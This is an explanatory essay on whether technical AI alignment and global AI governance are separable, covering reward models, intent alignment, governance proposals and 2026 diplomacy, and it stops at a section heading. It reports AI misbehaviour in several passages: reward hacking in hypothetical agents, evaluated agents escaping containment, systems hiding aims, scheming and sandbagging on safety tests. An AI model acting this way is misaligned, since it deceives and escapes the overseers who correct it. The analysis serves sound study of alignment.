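# Whether technical AI alignment and proposals for global governance are separable questions

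## What alignment and global governance mean, and five ways they could be separate

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue their intended aims. Global governance of AI means rules and institutions that bind or coordinate governments and companies across borders, with or without a world government. Alignment is mostly work for computer scientists, and governance is mostly work for diplomats, lawyers and politicians. But the same people often argue about both, and those who warn that nobody knows how to control a very capable AI system tend to end by asking for an international agreement. People disagree about whether the two questions are separable, meaning that someone could answer one and leave the other open. Some critics charge that alignment work turns into a campaign for world authority, meaning a body able to enforce decisions about AI on every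 state and company, including those that never consented.

Suppose a laboratory finds and publishes a method that reliably makes AI systems do what they are meant to do, even after they become more capable than the people who check them. But the method makes training slower and more expensive, and no law or agreement obliges anyone else to use it. One competitor adopts it, another uses a cheaper, less reliable imitation, and a third ignores it because its government wants results quickly. The technical problem is solved, but the world still contains powerful systems that nobody has aligned. Conversely, if every government signed a treaty that permitted only aligned systems before anyone knew how to build or recognise one, inspectors would not know what to test for.

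### What alignment researchers do

A large part of the work is training. Developers show people pairs of answers from a model and ask which is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. In another approach, the developer writes a list of rules and values, and the model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit them, which reduces the need for human judgements. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of the field, sorts most failures of both kinds of training under two headings. One is reward hacking, in which the system scores well without doing what the score is meant to measure. If the people who compare answers like a confident tone, a chatbot can learn to sound confident instead of being accurate. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which the score is right but the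 system learns the wrong aim from it. The survey gives the example of an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. When researchers moved the coin from its usual place at the end of the level, the agent often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The rest of the work is checking. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network to find out which internal features produce a given answer, hoping to catch a wrong aim before it shows in behaviour. Evaluators test a system by trying to provoke the behaviour they fear, which carries its own risks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* A defence and technology adviser, writing in The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to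 rename AI*, observes that developers can explain what their systems do more reliably than why they do it. So a good test result is better evidence of how a system behaves under test than of how it will behave elsewhere.

### Five levels of international authority

Global governance can take very little authority from states or nearly all of it. Most proposals fit one of five levels, ordered here from the weakest global authority to the strongest.

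The lowest level is shared scientific assessment, in which governments appoint experts to report on what AI systems can do and how they fail, and each government then acts as it likes. The UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for this purpose in 2025. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). It warned the same day that current safeguards are "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks), so he had reason to pick the starkest word available.

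Under voluntary standards, companies and governments agree on how developers should test and report, but nobody can force them to comply. A recent example is the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Élysée, President Emmanuel Macron's office, published on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose the known capabilities, limits and risks of their systems, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to build mechanisms for interrupting their operation. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, and that the French group CeSIA criticised the text for lacking enforcement power.

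Experience with cyberattacks partly supports the objection. A UN expert group on information security, which first met in 2004, set out 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in 2015, and the General Assembly later endorsed them. The columnist in The Indian Express points out that the norms remain voluntary and that attacks on critical infrastructure continue. But companies can still be pushed to follow a voluntary standard if their access to markets depends on it. Macron has argued for making acceptance of the Paris principles a condition of market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If large markets adopted that condition, a company that rejected the principles would lose customers even without a binding treaty.

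A binding treaty with verification goes a step further, because states accept obligations and some means of checking that the others comply. In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency inspects nuclear material in states that have accepted its safeguards. It reports breaches to the UN Security Council and has no forces of its own.

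What would such a treaty require? The columnist in The Indian Express would make four duties mandatory from the outset:

- independent testing, before release, of models above an agreed threshold of computing power
- reports of serious incidents to a shared international registry
- advance notice of large training runs
- proof that the developer can suspend or withdraw a system that behaves dangerously

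None of these would stop research, but other treaty proposals would. For example, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would halt the development of more capable general AI.

In a single international project, states jointly run one laboratory that develops the most advanced AI systems, and they agree not to compete with it. A treaty limits what AI developers may do, whereas a joint project replaces them. If outsiders remain free to compete, the project is just one more laboratory, owned by a group of states. Stopping them requires the kind of inspections a treaty would need, or something stronger.

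A world government, at the far end of the scale, would have general power over states, in taxation and war as much as in computing. A world authority over AI alone would be much narrower, but it would share the feature that people fear most in a world government, which is power over those who never agreed to it. It might or might not amount to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making agency that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. Whether a body counts as a world authority depends more on consent than on size. The atomic energy agency works in a great many countries but is not a world authority, because those countries accepted its inspectors. Even a tiny agency would be a world authority if it could switch off data centres in a country that had refused to sign.

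Most current proposals stop well short of world government. The statement from Stubb and Støre is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Aguirre goes much further, asking every country to license AI companies, hold their executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. These demands are harsh, but a national parliament could enact every one of them. The fear that each level prepares the way for the next is a prediction about politics, and it needs evidence beyond the wording of the proposals.

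A single government can also exert power over AI beyond its borders without an international body. In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users worldwide for 18 days.

### Where governments stood in late November 2026

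By late November 2026, almost everything governments had agreed on fell within the two lowest levels. They had only asked one another to explore the idea of a treaty with verification.

The September statement's 22 signatories include leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, such as Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Besides requesting an institution, they asked companies for mandatory testing by independent evaluators before deployment, and governments for common standards and shared incident reports. Hindustan Times lists the United States, China, Britain and France as absent, and India did not sign either. The coalition is broad, but it lacks the two countries that lead in AI, and a verification scheme without them would cover little frontier AI development.

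The United States has repeatedly rejected central control of AI. According to Aguirre's summary, President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in his address to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation". That phrase covers all five levels without separating them. But in the same speech he said that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and his government has been willing to coordinate with its main rival.

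That coordination began in late September, when Washington and Beijing agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before leaving for Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The article also reports plans for a direct channel through which either side could warn the other of a serious incident. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives the same account and includes his caution that neither country should have illusions about their differences. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved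 in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). It is unclear from public accounts whether officials had held a formal session of the dialogue by then. The announced terms let the two governments talk to and warn each other but give neither a right to inspect.

Bessent also took part in Macron's meeting of 9 November, but the United States was not among the first states to sign the Paris Call. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists these as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Later that month, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Macron put the number at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. According to dpa-AFX, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states at the same summit to begin discussions on a multilateral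 framework for managing AI risk.

A vote in the General Assembly's Second Committee, also in late November, shows that governments do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of global governance. They disagreed about who should write the rules, and in which forum, at least as much as about whether to have any. Russia had drafted a resolution affirming the UN's role in convening discussion of the non-military uses of AI. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) and 42 according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. China and India, which had not signed the September statement, voted in favour, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). Norway, which had launched that statement with Finland, voted against. Canada,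 speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks there had begun.

The full General Assembly was due to take up the Russian text in December. An informal UN meeting on responsible AI was set for 15 December, to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

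### Five senses of "separable"

People who disagree about whether alignment and global governance are separable often have different tests of separability in mind. For example, a chemist can develop a refrigerant that spares the ozone layer without holding any view on trade law, but the ozone layer will keep thinning until the big producers switch. The chemistry is separable from the politics as research, but not as a way of saving the ozone layer. For AI there are at least five such tests, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

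Alignment and governance are separable in definition if one can be defined without mentioning the other. Governance easily can, since a rule about who may train large models makes sense to people who have never heard of alignment. Alignment is harder, partly because researchers disagree about what it includes. Ji and colleagues define its aim as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, which does not mention institutions. A page later, they count governance as one of the four areas of alignment research and practice, beside learning from feedback, learning that survives a change of circumstances, and assurance. This wider usage makes the two inseparable by definition, which is a fact about the word and not evidence about the world. The more serious difficulty is that humans disagree, so "human intentions and values" does not specify whose. A narrower definition,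 intent alignment, covers only what a system's principal wants, but someone still has to decide which person, group or institution the system is built to serve.

Alignment and governance are separable in method if researchers can do alignment work without making political choices. One way to test this is to imagine two teams with opposed politics and ask whether they would build the same thing. They would probably build much the same tool for locating the features behind a model's answer, but probably wouldn't write the same list of principles for a model. Human feedback lies somewhere in between, since a company must decide whom to ask and what to tell them to look for. Ji and colleagues mention that the cultural backgrounds of the people who judge answers can introduce implicit biases, and that a single model of human preferences may poorly represent the values of a diverse society. Whether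 method and politics are separable may therefore differ by technique. It may also depend on whether the choice of alignment target (what a system is aligned to, and whose instructions or values those are) counts as part of the method or as an outside input.

*If one effort succeeds completely, does that suffice for a good result?* This is the test of separability in outcome, which the laboratory with its unused method illustrated. Even if every developer used the method, some dangers would remain, because misalignment is only one source of harm. Ji and colleagues also name misuse and negligence, and a system aligned with a criminal would help the criminal do harm. Similarly, governments can mandate tests before release, as the September signatories want, but a mandate can be only as effective as the tests available. Sufficiency is a high bar, and alignment and governance could each fall short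 of it and still do a great deal of good alone.

Separability in commitment is about whether accepting the risk commits a person to a world authority. To reach that conclusion, someone who thinks misaligned AI could be catastrophic must also believe that one developer's failure would endanger everyone, and that no weaker arrangement, such as national licensing or a treaty among the few states able to build the systems, could be enough to prevent it. They must also believe that the authority would not be a worse danger than the one it guards against. A person can accept the risk and deny any of these premises. Many people accept the risk without supporting a world authority. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in September that AI agents acting together might seize the internet within a year, perhaps within six months, unless more money and effort went into safeguards. According to The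 Indian Express, he urged the industry to slow down and committed his own company to giving independent evaluators permanent access. Critics can reply that such people have not followed their own premises to the end, and examples alone cannot answer that objection without a step-by-step examination of the argument.

The last kind of separability is organisational, and concerns whether the same people should do both kinds of work. At present they often do. Heads of AI companies, ministers and researchers such as Yoshua Bengio all joined Macron's meeting in November, and Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman briefed the UN Security Council in September. The case for overlap is that people who write rules about testing should understand the tests. Against it, some observers suspect that chief executives who ask for regulation want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. There is also a suspicion that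 research institutes drift from technical alignment to governance without any new evidence or argument to justify the change. Biometric Update describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN provides a forum, standards bodies write technical requirements, national governments enforce them and independent evaluators check compliance, though who holds which powers is still unsettled. How to staff such a system depends on skill, trust and conflicts of interest, and the answer on commitment does not settle it. A person could conclude that the risk calls for a treaty and also that alignment researchers are the wrong people to lobby for it.

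## Defining alignment without saying whose aims it serves

Separability is easiest to defend as a claim about definitions, and the best source for that defence is a short blog post by Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The operator is the system's principal, and Christiano later called this property, more specifically, intent alignment. The definition leaves out much that people expect the word "alignment" to cover, including competence.

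Suppose a system buys apples for its principal because it thinks the principal likes them, but the principal prefers oranges. Christiano counts the system as aligned because it was trying to do what the principal wanted. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Under this definition, an aligned system can also misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

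Christiano's formula also sets no condition on who the principal, H, may be, so an AI can count as aligned whether or not H is good. He separates the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right.

The number of developers who adopt the method also does not affect whether a system meets the definition. Christiano does not discuss this in the post, but it follows because the definition relates one system to one principal.

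He does not think the omitted problems are small. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan (2021), he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, which he called a minority of humanity's likely shortfall from its potential. He also said that people who disliked what AI systems were doing might have no other way to get things done as efficiently, so opting out could be a very hard coordination problem. He prefers the narrow definition because the problems a wider one would add seem to him much less urgent and likely to need totally different techniques. Someone could reject that ranking and still find a separate word for the narrow problem useful.

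### The principal as a free variable

"X is taller than Y" makes sense before anyone says who X and Y are. Logicians call such placeholders free variables. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on rival meanings of "AI alignment", begin from the observation that alignment is a relation of this kind, so that anyone who uses the word owes an account of what is aligned and with what. Christiano's definition leaves the principal blank, and that allows an argument for studying alignment without any politics:

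1. "System S tries to do what principal P wants" means the same whoever P is.
2. The known ways for S to fail, such as reward hacking and deception, arise for any P.
3. So researchers can study those failures before anyone chooses P.

The conclusion needs both premises, because a phrase can keep its meaning while the task it describes gets harder. "X can lift Y" means the same for a feather and a piano, but someone who has practised lifting feathers has learned little about lifting pianos. The argument therefore also depends on the failures having causes unrelated to who is in charge.

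This can be tested by imagining three principals who use the same AI agent, which reads reports, instructs staff and learns from a score. A hospital wants patients to wait less, and scores the agent on recorded waiting times. The agent learns to have receptionists register patients later, so the recorded wait falls while patients wait as long as before. A dictator wants no unrest, and scores the agent on how few protests his provincial governors report. The agent learns to pressure the governors until they stop reporting protests. A world assembly wants states to respect a limit on large training runs, and scores the agent on how few violations its inspectors find. The agent learns to send the inspectors to places where there are no violations.

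All three have the same problem, reward hacking, and an engineer would try to fix each in much the same way, by measuring the waiting, the unrest or the computing through a channel the agent cannot influence. A researcher working for the hospital could discover this fix, and the dictator's engineers could use it unchanged.

Deception can also be described without saying whose aims the system should serve. Jha and colleagues describe the worry that a system that is smarter than its developers and has different aims will have an incentive to hide those aims until nobody can interfere. This requires that the system's aims differ from its principal's and that the principal, whether it runs a hospital or a police state, would correct the system on finding out.

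The premise is less secure when the principal's wishes are unusual. The hospital can train its agent to be honest with everyone, but a dictator who wants to mislead the public needs an agent that lies fluently to millions of people and never to him, which may well be harder to train. Still, the failures that worry alignment researchers most seem general enough that much of the work can proceed without specifying P.

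### Direct and social alignment

Many definitions of alignment refer to "our" values or to what "we" want. Korinek and Balwit (2022) complain in *Aligned with Whom?* that it is often unclear whether "we" means the person running the system or all of humanity. They propose the terms direct alignment and social alignment. A directly aligned system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how this affects anyone else. Social alignment requires goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody the system affects. The difference lies in externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who never agreed to them.

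Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, a developer who builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network. The model also makes its users more politically polarised. If Mark finds this out and carries on, they class the result as a failure of social alignment, because the system does what he wants but harms other people. If he is dismayed, they class the same result as a failure of direct alignment, because he cared about polarisation and gave the system too narrow a goal.

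The software and the damage are the same in both versions, and only Mark's wishes differ. This limits the argument from the free variable. Researchers can study how failures happen without choosing a principal, but they cannot tell whether a particular system has failed until they know what its principal wants.

Korinek and Balwit assign social alignment to governance because developers have much less reason to solve it than direct alignment. Developers need direct alignment for their products to do what they want, but have less incentive to avoid harming other people. A better training method would help the indifferent Mark keep people on his site but wouldn't help the people the site polarises, because the problem is a conflict of interest, not a technical fault. Korinek and Balwit's remedies therefore change what operators may do or what it costs them: informal norms, bans, minimum standards,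 taxes on harmful uses, and impact assessments like those that precede a new motorway.

A national government can do nearly all of these things by itself. Korinek and Balwit regard the country as the most important level for many questions, and turn to the global level largely because countries compete, above all militarily. Their division of labour therefore assigns a task to governance but not to global governance, much less to a world authority.

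The division between the two terms is also less tidy than it looks. Korinek and Balwit want society to impose some norms directly on AI systems as well as on the people who run them. A bank's lending system, for example, would have to be unbiased whatever the bank preferred, so an engineer would have to build the legislature's rule into it alongside the bank's wishes. The technical task is still to make the system follow instructions, but the instructions now come from two sources, and someone has to decide which prevails.

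### Principals without a single will

It is hard to maintain that "what P wants" means the same thing whoever P is when P can be a group. Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal case that avoids this difficulty, in which society has a complete ranking of all the options and builds and runs the system itself. Society would then be the operator, and social alignment would reduce to direct alignment. In practice society has no such ranking because, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even when each voter's ranking is consistent.

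In a hypothetical case, the world assembly has three equal blocs choosing between a ban on large training runs, a licensing scheme and no rule.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | ban | licences | no rule |
| East | licences | no rule | ban |
| South | no rule | ban | licences |

North and South prefer a ban to licences, North and East prefer licences to no rule, and East and South prefer no rule to a ban. Whichever option the assembly adopts, two thirds of it would prefer another, so it has no collective preference for a system to try to satisfy. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Given a few modest conditions, every method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can fail in some such way unless one person dictates the result. This makes the dictator, in this respect,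 the easiest to serve of the three principals in the earlier test.

A defender can answer that groups give instructions through procedures, so P's wish is whatever the assembly's vote produces. That makes the definition usable, but in this example the order of voting decides the result. If the chair puts the ban against licences first, the ban wins and then loses to no rule. If the chair starts with licences against no rule, licences win and then lose to the ban. If the chair starts with no rule against the ban, no rule wins and then loses to licences. An engineer needs no opinion on AI policy to build a system that obeys the vote, but whoever designs the procedure has already made a political choice.

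Korinek and Balwit propose another solution. People who cannot agree on how to rank every option can often still agree that some are worse than others, which gives a partial ordering. A system would be socially aligned, on their definition, if it never acted against that ordering. Larger groups tend to agree on less. For humanity as a whole, Korinek and Balwit's examples of near-universal agreement are basic safety measures against human extinction, human involvement in the most momentous decisions of autonomous weapons, and not replacing all human labour without making sure that people have enough to survive. Where there is no such agreement, a system has no instruction from humanity to follow, and they think the purpose of governance is to settle these disagreements.

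This problem also arises to some extent with a single person, who also wants things that conflict. Christiano concedes that his definition is extremely imprecise, that "what H wants" is even more problematic than "trying", and that clarifying the phrase is part of the alignment problem. Clarifying what one principal wants might take psychology and good questions, but clarifying what an assembly wants is closer to writing a constitution, which brings in some of the politics the definition was meant to exclude.

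### A method that also works for a censor

If alignment methods work for any principal, they also work for bad ones. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) accuse their own field of unintentionally building a censor's toolkit on these grounds. The paper's central claim is that alignment methods are "purpose-agnostic tools", and that whoever defines the intentions and values determines whether the resulting system serves safety or oppression. It won the award for outstanding position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, according to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026).

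Developers shape a chatbot at several stages, and Ball and Hackemann find that each has been used for political ends. Before training, Chinese companies filter out text that matches lists of forbidden keywords. Later they teach the model what to refuse. China's internet regulator reportedly requires them to test models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Once a chatbot is in use, a separate filter can catch what training missed. Journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

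Their main example from the United States is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, and the changes that followed apparently came through the system prompt, hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This is the easiest way to steer a model, and anyone who runs one can do it in minutes. But an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also produced antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler. Whatever one thinks of the aim, a short instruction had effects far beyond its wording, and the hospital and the world assembly would also have to fear this kind of failure.

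There is good evidence that such uses happen, but weaker evidence of how much alignment research contributes to them. Keyword lists owe little to that research, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that governments have blunter means, such as keeping foreign models out of the country. Most of their cases also concern what a chatbot will talk about, so they provide less evidence about work such as detecting a system's hidden aims. A censor might use that work too, but mainly to make sure that his own system was loyal.

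Reboot's essay *ai alignment is censorship* goes beyond calling alignment "dual-use" and equates it with censorship, because alignment techniques make some outputs more likely and others less likely. That reasoning is too broad, since teaching a model to spell does the same. Ball and Hackemann's criterion is narrower. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor contest it.

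The charge of censorship fails as an objection to separability in definition because it depends on that separability. A censor can borrow the method only because the method does not specify a principal. The charge does weaken the inference that researchers who leave the principal, P, blank have no responsibility for who fills it in. Ball and Hackemann also have to go outside the technical definition to tell a use from a misuse, and they turn to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a product of international politics. They do not want alignment research to stop. Their remedies are audits, better tests for political bias and suppression, public education and competition between many models. They favour a variety of providers over a single one because they worry about concentrated power.

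### Technical aims that compete

The argument from the free variable also assumes that the failures form one subject, which researchers could work through in any order. Jha and colleagues deny this. They find three ideals in the research literature, all under the name of alignment:

- Task Reliability: the system does what its users or developers want it to do.
- Social Judiciousness: the system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
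- Takeover Avoidance: the system does not steer the world towards undesirable results, the feared case being a highly capable system that escapes human control.

These aims can conflict. Someone worried about misinformation will want models to make things up less often. Someone worried about takeover may hesitate, because a model that knows the facts better, including those about its own situation, is better equipped to scheme against its overseers or deliberately underperform on a safety test. Similarly, developers can please users by training a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable, but this may teach the model to hide its intent without changing it.

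Nobody knows how often such conflicts arise. Jha and colleagues argue from concepts and examples, and they leave future experiments to test whether fewer hallucinations are linked to a greater capacity for scheming. They acknowledge that some work, such as filtering training data, can serve several ideals at once. But even occasional conflict makes "study the failures first" an incomplete research plan, because somebody has to decide which failures matter most.

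That decision need not be about whose aims the system serves. As Jha and colleagues point out, almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who neglect the risk mostly do so because they find it implausible. Two teams could work for the same hospital and share the same politics, yet still disagree about whether a more knowledgeable model is safer. This is a dispute about facts, and it doesn't undermine the separation between alignment and governance.

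Social Judiciousness is different because calling a trend undesirable requires a standard from outside the system, and people disagree about that standard. It also widens what is being judged from the software alone to include the people and institutions around it. Nobody can fully define alignment in this sense without saying something about how society should be. So alignment and governance can be defined separately if alignment means intent alignment, but not if it has this wider meaning, and a government that writes "alignment" into law has to say which it means. Jha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent without distinguishing the ideals, although auditing for demographic bias requires quite different methods from auditing for the ability to self-replicate.

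### Neutral tools

Defenders of the narrow definition can reply to most of this that alignment is no worse than other tools, which also work for whoever uses them. Ball and Hackemann themselves note that nuclear physics gave the world both power stations and bombs. They also sketch a libertarian view, which they don't share, that people can write radical pamphlets in Microsoft Word and nobody expects Microsoft to read every document. For these defenders, the fact that an alignment method serves any principal is no reason to mix the engineering with the politics.

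This succeeds as a defence of the definition but does less to settle who should get the tool. Physics is neutral too, yet governments restrict who may enrich uranium, and they set up inspections partly because the same knowledge serves every purpose. The comparison with Word is weaker still, since Word does not act on the pamphlet. Dictators have always depended on officials and soldiers who might leak, stall or refuse. A capable system that reliably did what its principal wanted could replace them, which is why some people fear a seizure of power with aligned AI. The choice of whose aims a system serves, which the definition leaves open, therefore matters more as the alignment method improves.

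Studying the failures before choosing P is also difficult in practice. Researchers can leave P unspecified in a definition but not in a training run, if only because somebody has to choose the people who judge the answers. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the technical and normative questions are linked, but even someone who disagrees with him has to specify P before the first experiment. Unless somebody else has a say, the company that pays for the training makes that choice.

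## Whether the technical method already decides whose values count

Alignment and governance would be separable in method if engineers could perfect a way of putting values into an AI system and leave the choice of values to others. Iason Gabriel calls the claim that they can the "simple thesis". In 2020 he argued that it may well be false, because the way engineers build a system can limit which values they can put into it.

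Gabriel's main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward over time. Act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is whichever produces the most happiness overall, has nearly the same structure, so a utilitarian could give an engineer a goal in the form the method needs. Someone who believes in rights could not do this, because a right rules out certain acts however much good they would do. If the engineer expresses the right as a penalty of 1,000 points for breaking a promise, the system will break a promise whenever the expected gain is more than 1,000 points. Some methods impose limits instead of penalties, but Gabriel notes that somebody must specify those limits completely in advance, and that the resulting systems respect them only approximately.

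He also thought that moral theories built on giving reasons, such as Kant's, were beyond most systems of the time. That point is now weaker, because language models can discuss reasons at length and developers train them on written principles that include prohibitions. But the training still converts each principle into a score, so a model that can explain a prohibition well may trade it off against something else.

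Gabriel argues that if a system learns its values from people's behaviour, someone still has to choose which people it learns from. They must decide whether to include the behaviour of sociopaths, or who counts as a moral expert worth imitating. He still thinks engineers should aim for methods compatible with many values, but says they will have to work for that compatibility.

### Six alignment targets

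Gabriel also distinguishes six things that a system could be aligned with, which can all differ even when the system has only one principal. Suppose a man asks his AI assistant to book the cheapest flight to his sister's wedding.

| Target | What the system does | What the assistant might book |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what he tells it to do | the cheapest flight, which lands the day after the wedding |
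| Expressed intentions | what he means | the cheapest flight that arrives in time |
| Revealed preferences | what his behaviour shows he prefers | business class, because he usually pays to upgrade |
| Informed preferences | what he would want if he were rational and informed | a flight a week later, because his sister has moved the date and he has not heard |
| Interests | what is objectively good for him | a daytime flight, because he has a weak heart and needs sleep |
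| Values | what it morally ought to do, as he or his society sees it | a train, because of the flight's emissions |

Intent alignment is close to the second row. Gabriel thinks it is not enough, since a person can intend something foolish or cruel. Preferences have similar faults, and people who have been poor for a long time may have learned to want less than they deserve. Interests are a better guide, but stealing can be in someone's interest. He therefore favours moral principles that let people direct a system within limits, but this does not settle who chooses the principles.

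The six targets also need different evidence. A record of the man's past bookings is enough to estimate his revealed preferences, but it contains almost nothing about his heart or about what he owes to the climate. So an engineer who decides what data to collect has already ruled out some targets, perhaps without noticing.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

The reward model, which developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer, is the most widely studied case of a political choice built into a technical method. The standard procedure gives each answer a score *u* and assumes that the probability that someone chooses answer A over answer B is e^*u*(A) / (e^*u*(A) + e^*u*(B)). Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This works well if everyone has roughly the same taste and individual choices differ from it only by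 chance, but people also have different tastes.

Suppose a chatbot gets a question about assisted dying. Answer A recommends a position, answer B sets out the arguments on each side, and answer C declines to discuss it. Of the raters, 55 per cent rank A over B over C, because they want a recommendation and dislike refusals. The other 45 per cent rank B over C over A, because they would rather hear nothing than be told what to think. If every pair comes up equally often, the answers win these shares of their comparisons:

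| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.225 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but the reward model ranks B first. The best-fitting scores are about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. From these, the model predicts that B will beat A in 63 per cent of comparisons, although B wins only 45 per cent. It gets this pair wrong because it uses the same score for an answer in every comparison. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, so B's unanimous victory over C also raises its predicted win rate against A.

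Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard procedure ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would, given unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. In a Borda election with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. A hundred of the raters above would give B 145 points, A 110 and C 45.

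This result isn't obviously bad, since B is the only answer that nobody ranks last, and a mediator might well have picked it. But choosing B favors compromise over majority rule, and people have disputed for centuries which of the two a group should follow. Most developers who use the procedure probably never meant to take a side.

The Borda count also has weaknesses. One is that it gives power to whoever runs the comparisons. If the developer leaves out C, which is no one's favourite, A beats B by 55 to 45 and comes first, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Raters also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If all of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, the averages become 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, and A wins. This works only if more than 35 of the 55 take part, so a few dishonest raters could not change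 the result, but an organised campaign might.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer American students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a few seconds, but some poorer students never learn that they could afford to go. A method that averaged the benefit to each student would keep the information. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover that average from comparisons alone, because different strengths of feeling can produce identical choices. They add that giving extra weight to the people who feel most strongly could also be dangerous.

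### What the usual methods can get wrong

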